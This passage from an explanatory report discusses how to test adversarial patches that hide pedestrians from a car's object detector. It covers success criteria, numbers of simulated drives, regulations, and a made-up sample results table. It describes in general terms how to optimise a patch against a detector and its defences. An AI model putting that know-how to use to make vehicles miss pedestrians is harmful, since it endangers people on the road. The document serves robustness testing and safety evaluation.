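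An attack designed for an undefended model may fail against a defence that a better attack would beat. An attack designed for the wrong criterion can fail in the same way, so a tester should adapt the attack to the criterion as well as to the defence. For SMIRK, the attack should account for the check for unusual images and the radar trigger.

Designing an attack directly for collisions is difficult because whether a drive ends in a collision gives little guidance on how to change the patch. A practical compromise is to optimise a smoother measure, such as the detector's confidence between 60 and 19 metres, and then use simulated drives to choose among several candidate patches.

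After selecting an attack, the tester should measure its success rate on new drives. Suppose ten candidate attacks each have a true collision rate of 20%, and the tester tries each one in ten drives. There is a 72% chance that at least one will cause four or more collisions by luck. If the tester selected that attack and reported its result from those drives, the reported rate would be at least twice the true rate.

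### The case for the simple count

The strongest argument for counting detector errors is that nearly anyone can do it. A tester needs only a detector, labelled images and an attack, not a vehicle, planner or brakes. Hundreds of research groups can run the same test on the same images, but no test with a real car can be repeated that widely. Nguyen and colleagues call real-world tests of attacks and defences "exceptionally costly", and Shen and colleagues cite a price of about $250,000 for one suitable vehicle, excluding the test track and staff. This helps explain why 90.5% of the attacks and defences they reviewed had a component-level test.

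Simulation is cheaper and safer, but the number of drives grows quickly. Shen and colleagues tested stop signs under 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. If no drive fails, 299 drives are enough to show that the failure rate for one combination is below 1%. Covering all 45 would take 13,455 drives, or more than nine days of continuous simulation at one minute per drive, for a single patch on a single vehicle.

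A closed-loop test result would apply only to a narrow set of conditions. SMIRK's conditions are limited to country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Even the US braking tests use dry roads and exclude rain and fog. Because the result also depends on the tracker and the brakes, it may be out of date after a software update.

A simple count can also reveal a weakness before it becomes dangerous. If a patch hides a pedestrian in two of every five frames, a car that brakes on the first accepted detection will still stop. Another car with the same detector might not stop if it requires five consecutive detections. A company that sells detectors to several carmakers may not know how each will use the output, so it has good reason to fix a weakness that the first car tolerates.

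The simple count partly avoids arguments about how many false alarms are as bad as a missed pedestrian, but weighting them equally is also a value judgement. Success rates from different papers are also seldom comparable at present, though driving simulations have the same problem. Shen and colleagues say that their results are comparable only if the scenario is the same and the metric is calculated in the same way.

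On balance, the simple count is a good first test, and it takes few enough resources to run often. It should not be the basis for claims about danger on the road, because a misread label is not equivalent to a collision.

### Three purposes, three kinds of test

A tester looking for weaknesses should use a broad criterion. Counting any error is reasonable because the aim is to list failures to investigate, and a harmless error may point to a serious one. The tester can then follow the procedure in reverse and ask whether each failure could last long enough, in the right place, to change what the vehicle does.

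Comparing defences takes a fixed set of images or scenes, an attack adapted to each defence, and separate counts for missed, false and mislabelled objects. A defence can reduce one kind of error by causing another. SMIRK's check for unusual images did this on ordinary, unattacked data. These are the errors within 80 metres in the verification data, which contained about 158,000 images at that range:

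| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

The check removed 93% of the false positives but made missed pedestrians 14 times as common. The system still met its limit on missed pedestrians, so accepting this trade-off may have been sensible, but a tester who reported only one of the two counts would have hidden it.

To claim that a vehicle is safe against an attack, a tester usually needs closed-loop tests of that vehicle, with its own settings and an attack designed to cause the harm. Evidence about accidental errors isn't enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes the link between a component and the system as a contract, in which the component must reach a stated performance as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. An adversarial patch may break those assumptions,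 and the contract then no longer guarantees that performance.

A detector test can support a safety claim by itself only if a strong adaptive attack can't change the detector's output in any relevant frame. The tracker and planner then receive the same detections as they would without the attack, so the attack can't affect them through the detector. This result would also carry over to other vehicles better than a closed-loop result does, though a stronger attack could still succeed.

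### What regulations and standards require

Three documents bear on manipulated inputs, and none of them fixes a success criterion for attacks on object detectors.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, entered into force in January 2021. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Carmakers must assess the risks to each vehicle type and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of their security measures before approval. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, but a patch in front of a camera could arguably count too. The regulation sets no maximum success rate for such an attack.

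ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers harm from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and hardware faults in AI components. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for these components and show that the components meet them. This fits the procedure above, but developers choose the metrics and limits themselves. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434. The related safety standard ISO 21448 excludes them altogether, as Borg and colleagues note.

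The most explicit rule is Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate them and, where appropriate, to have measures against inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must state their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't specify which metrics to use. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

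Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The EU only has to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it adopts new rules under those laws. A fixed criterion may also take time. In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's research centre listed measuring robustness against attacks as an open problem in testing whether AI products comply with the law.

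The US braking standard sets a criterion, but its tests involve no attack. A tester could repeat them with a patch on the dummy or beside the road, which would at least give different studies a common definition of failure. The current text applies to most new light vehicles from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, proposed delaying this until 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). A Reuters story in Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, reports that the agency is also asking for comments on possible technical changes. Anyone who borrows the criterion should therefore say which version they used.

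### What to report

The right-hand column is a made-up report on a patch designed to hide pedestrians from a system like SMIRK.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim of the attack | Lower the detector's confidence in the pedestrian between 60 and 19 metres |
| Success criterion | The car touches the dummy; impact speed reported separately |
| Unit | One drive |
| Thresholds | Detector confidence of 0.45; no IoU threshold, because the criterion is contact |
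| Failures without the attack | Contact in 2 of 100 drives with no patch and 6 of 100 with a random pattern |
| Results by effect and distance | Contact in 31 of 100 drives; pedestrian missed in 35% of frames from 60 to 40 metres and 70% from 40 to 19 metres; wrong label in under 1% of frames; no false braking |
| System settings | 54 km/h, daylight, full braking after one accepted detection, software version |
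| Number of runs | 100 for each condition, with a new starting position each time |

Failures that occur without an attack matter most at high speeds and in low light, where current braking systems struggled in NHTSA's tests, according to CollisionWeek.

The number of runs limits how strong a claim of safety can be. Showing with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1% takes 299 independent drives without a collision, or 473 if the tester plans to allow one. Repeating an identical simulation 299 times doesn't count, because it produces the same drive each time.
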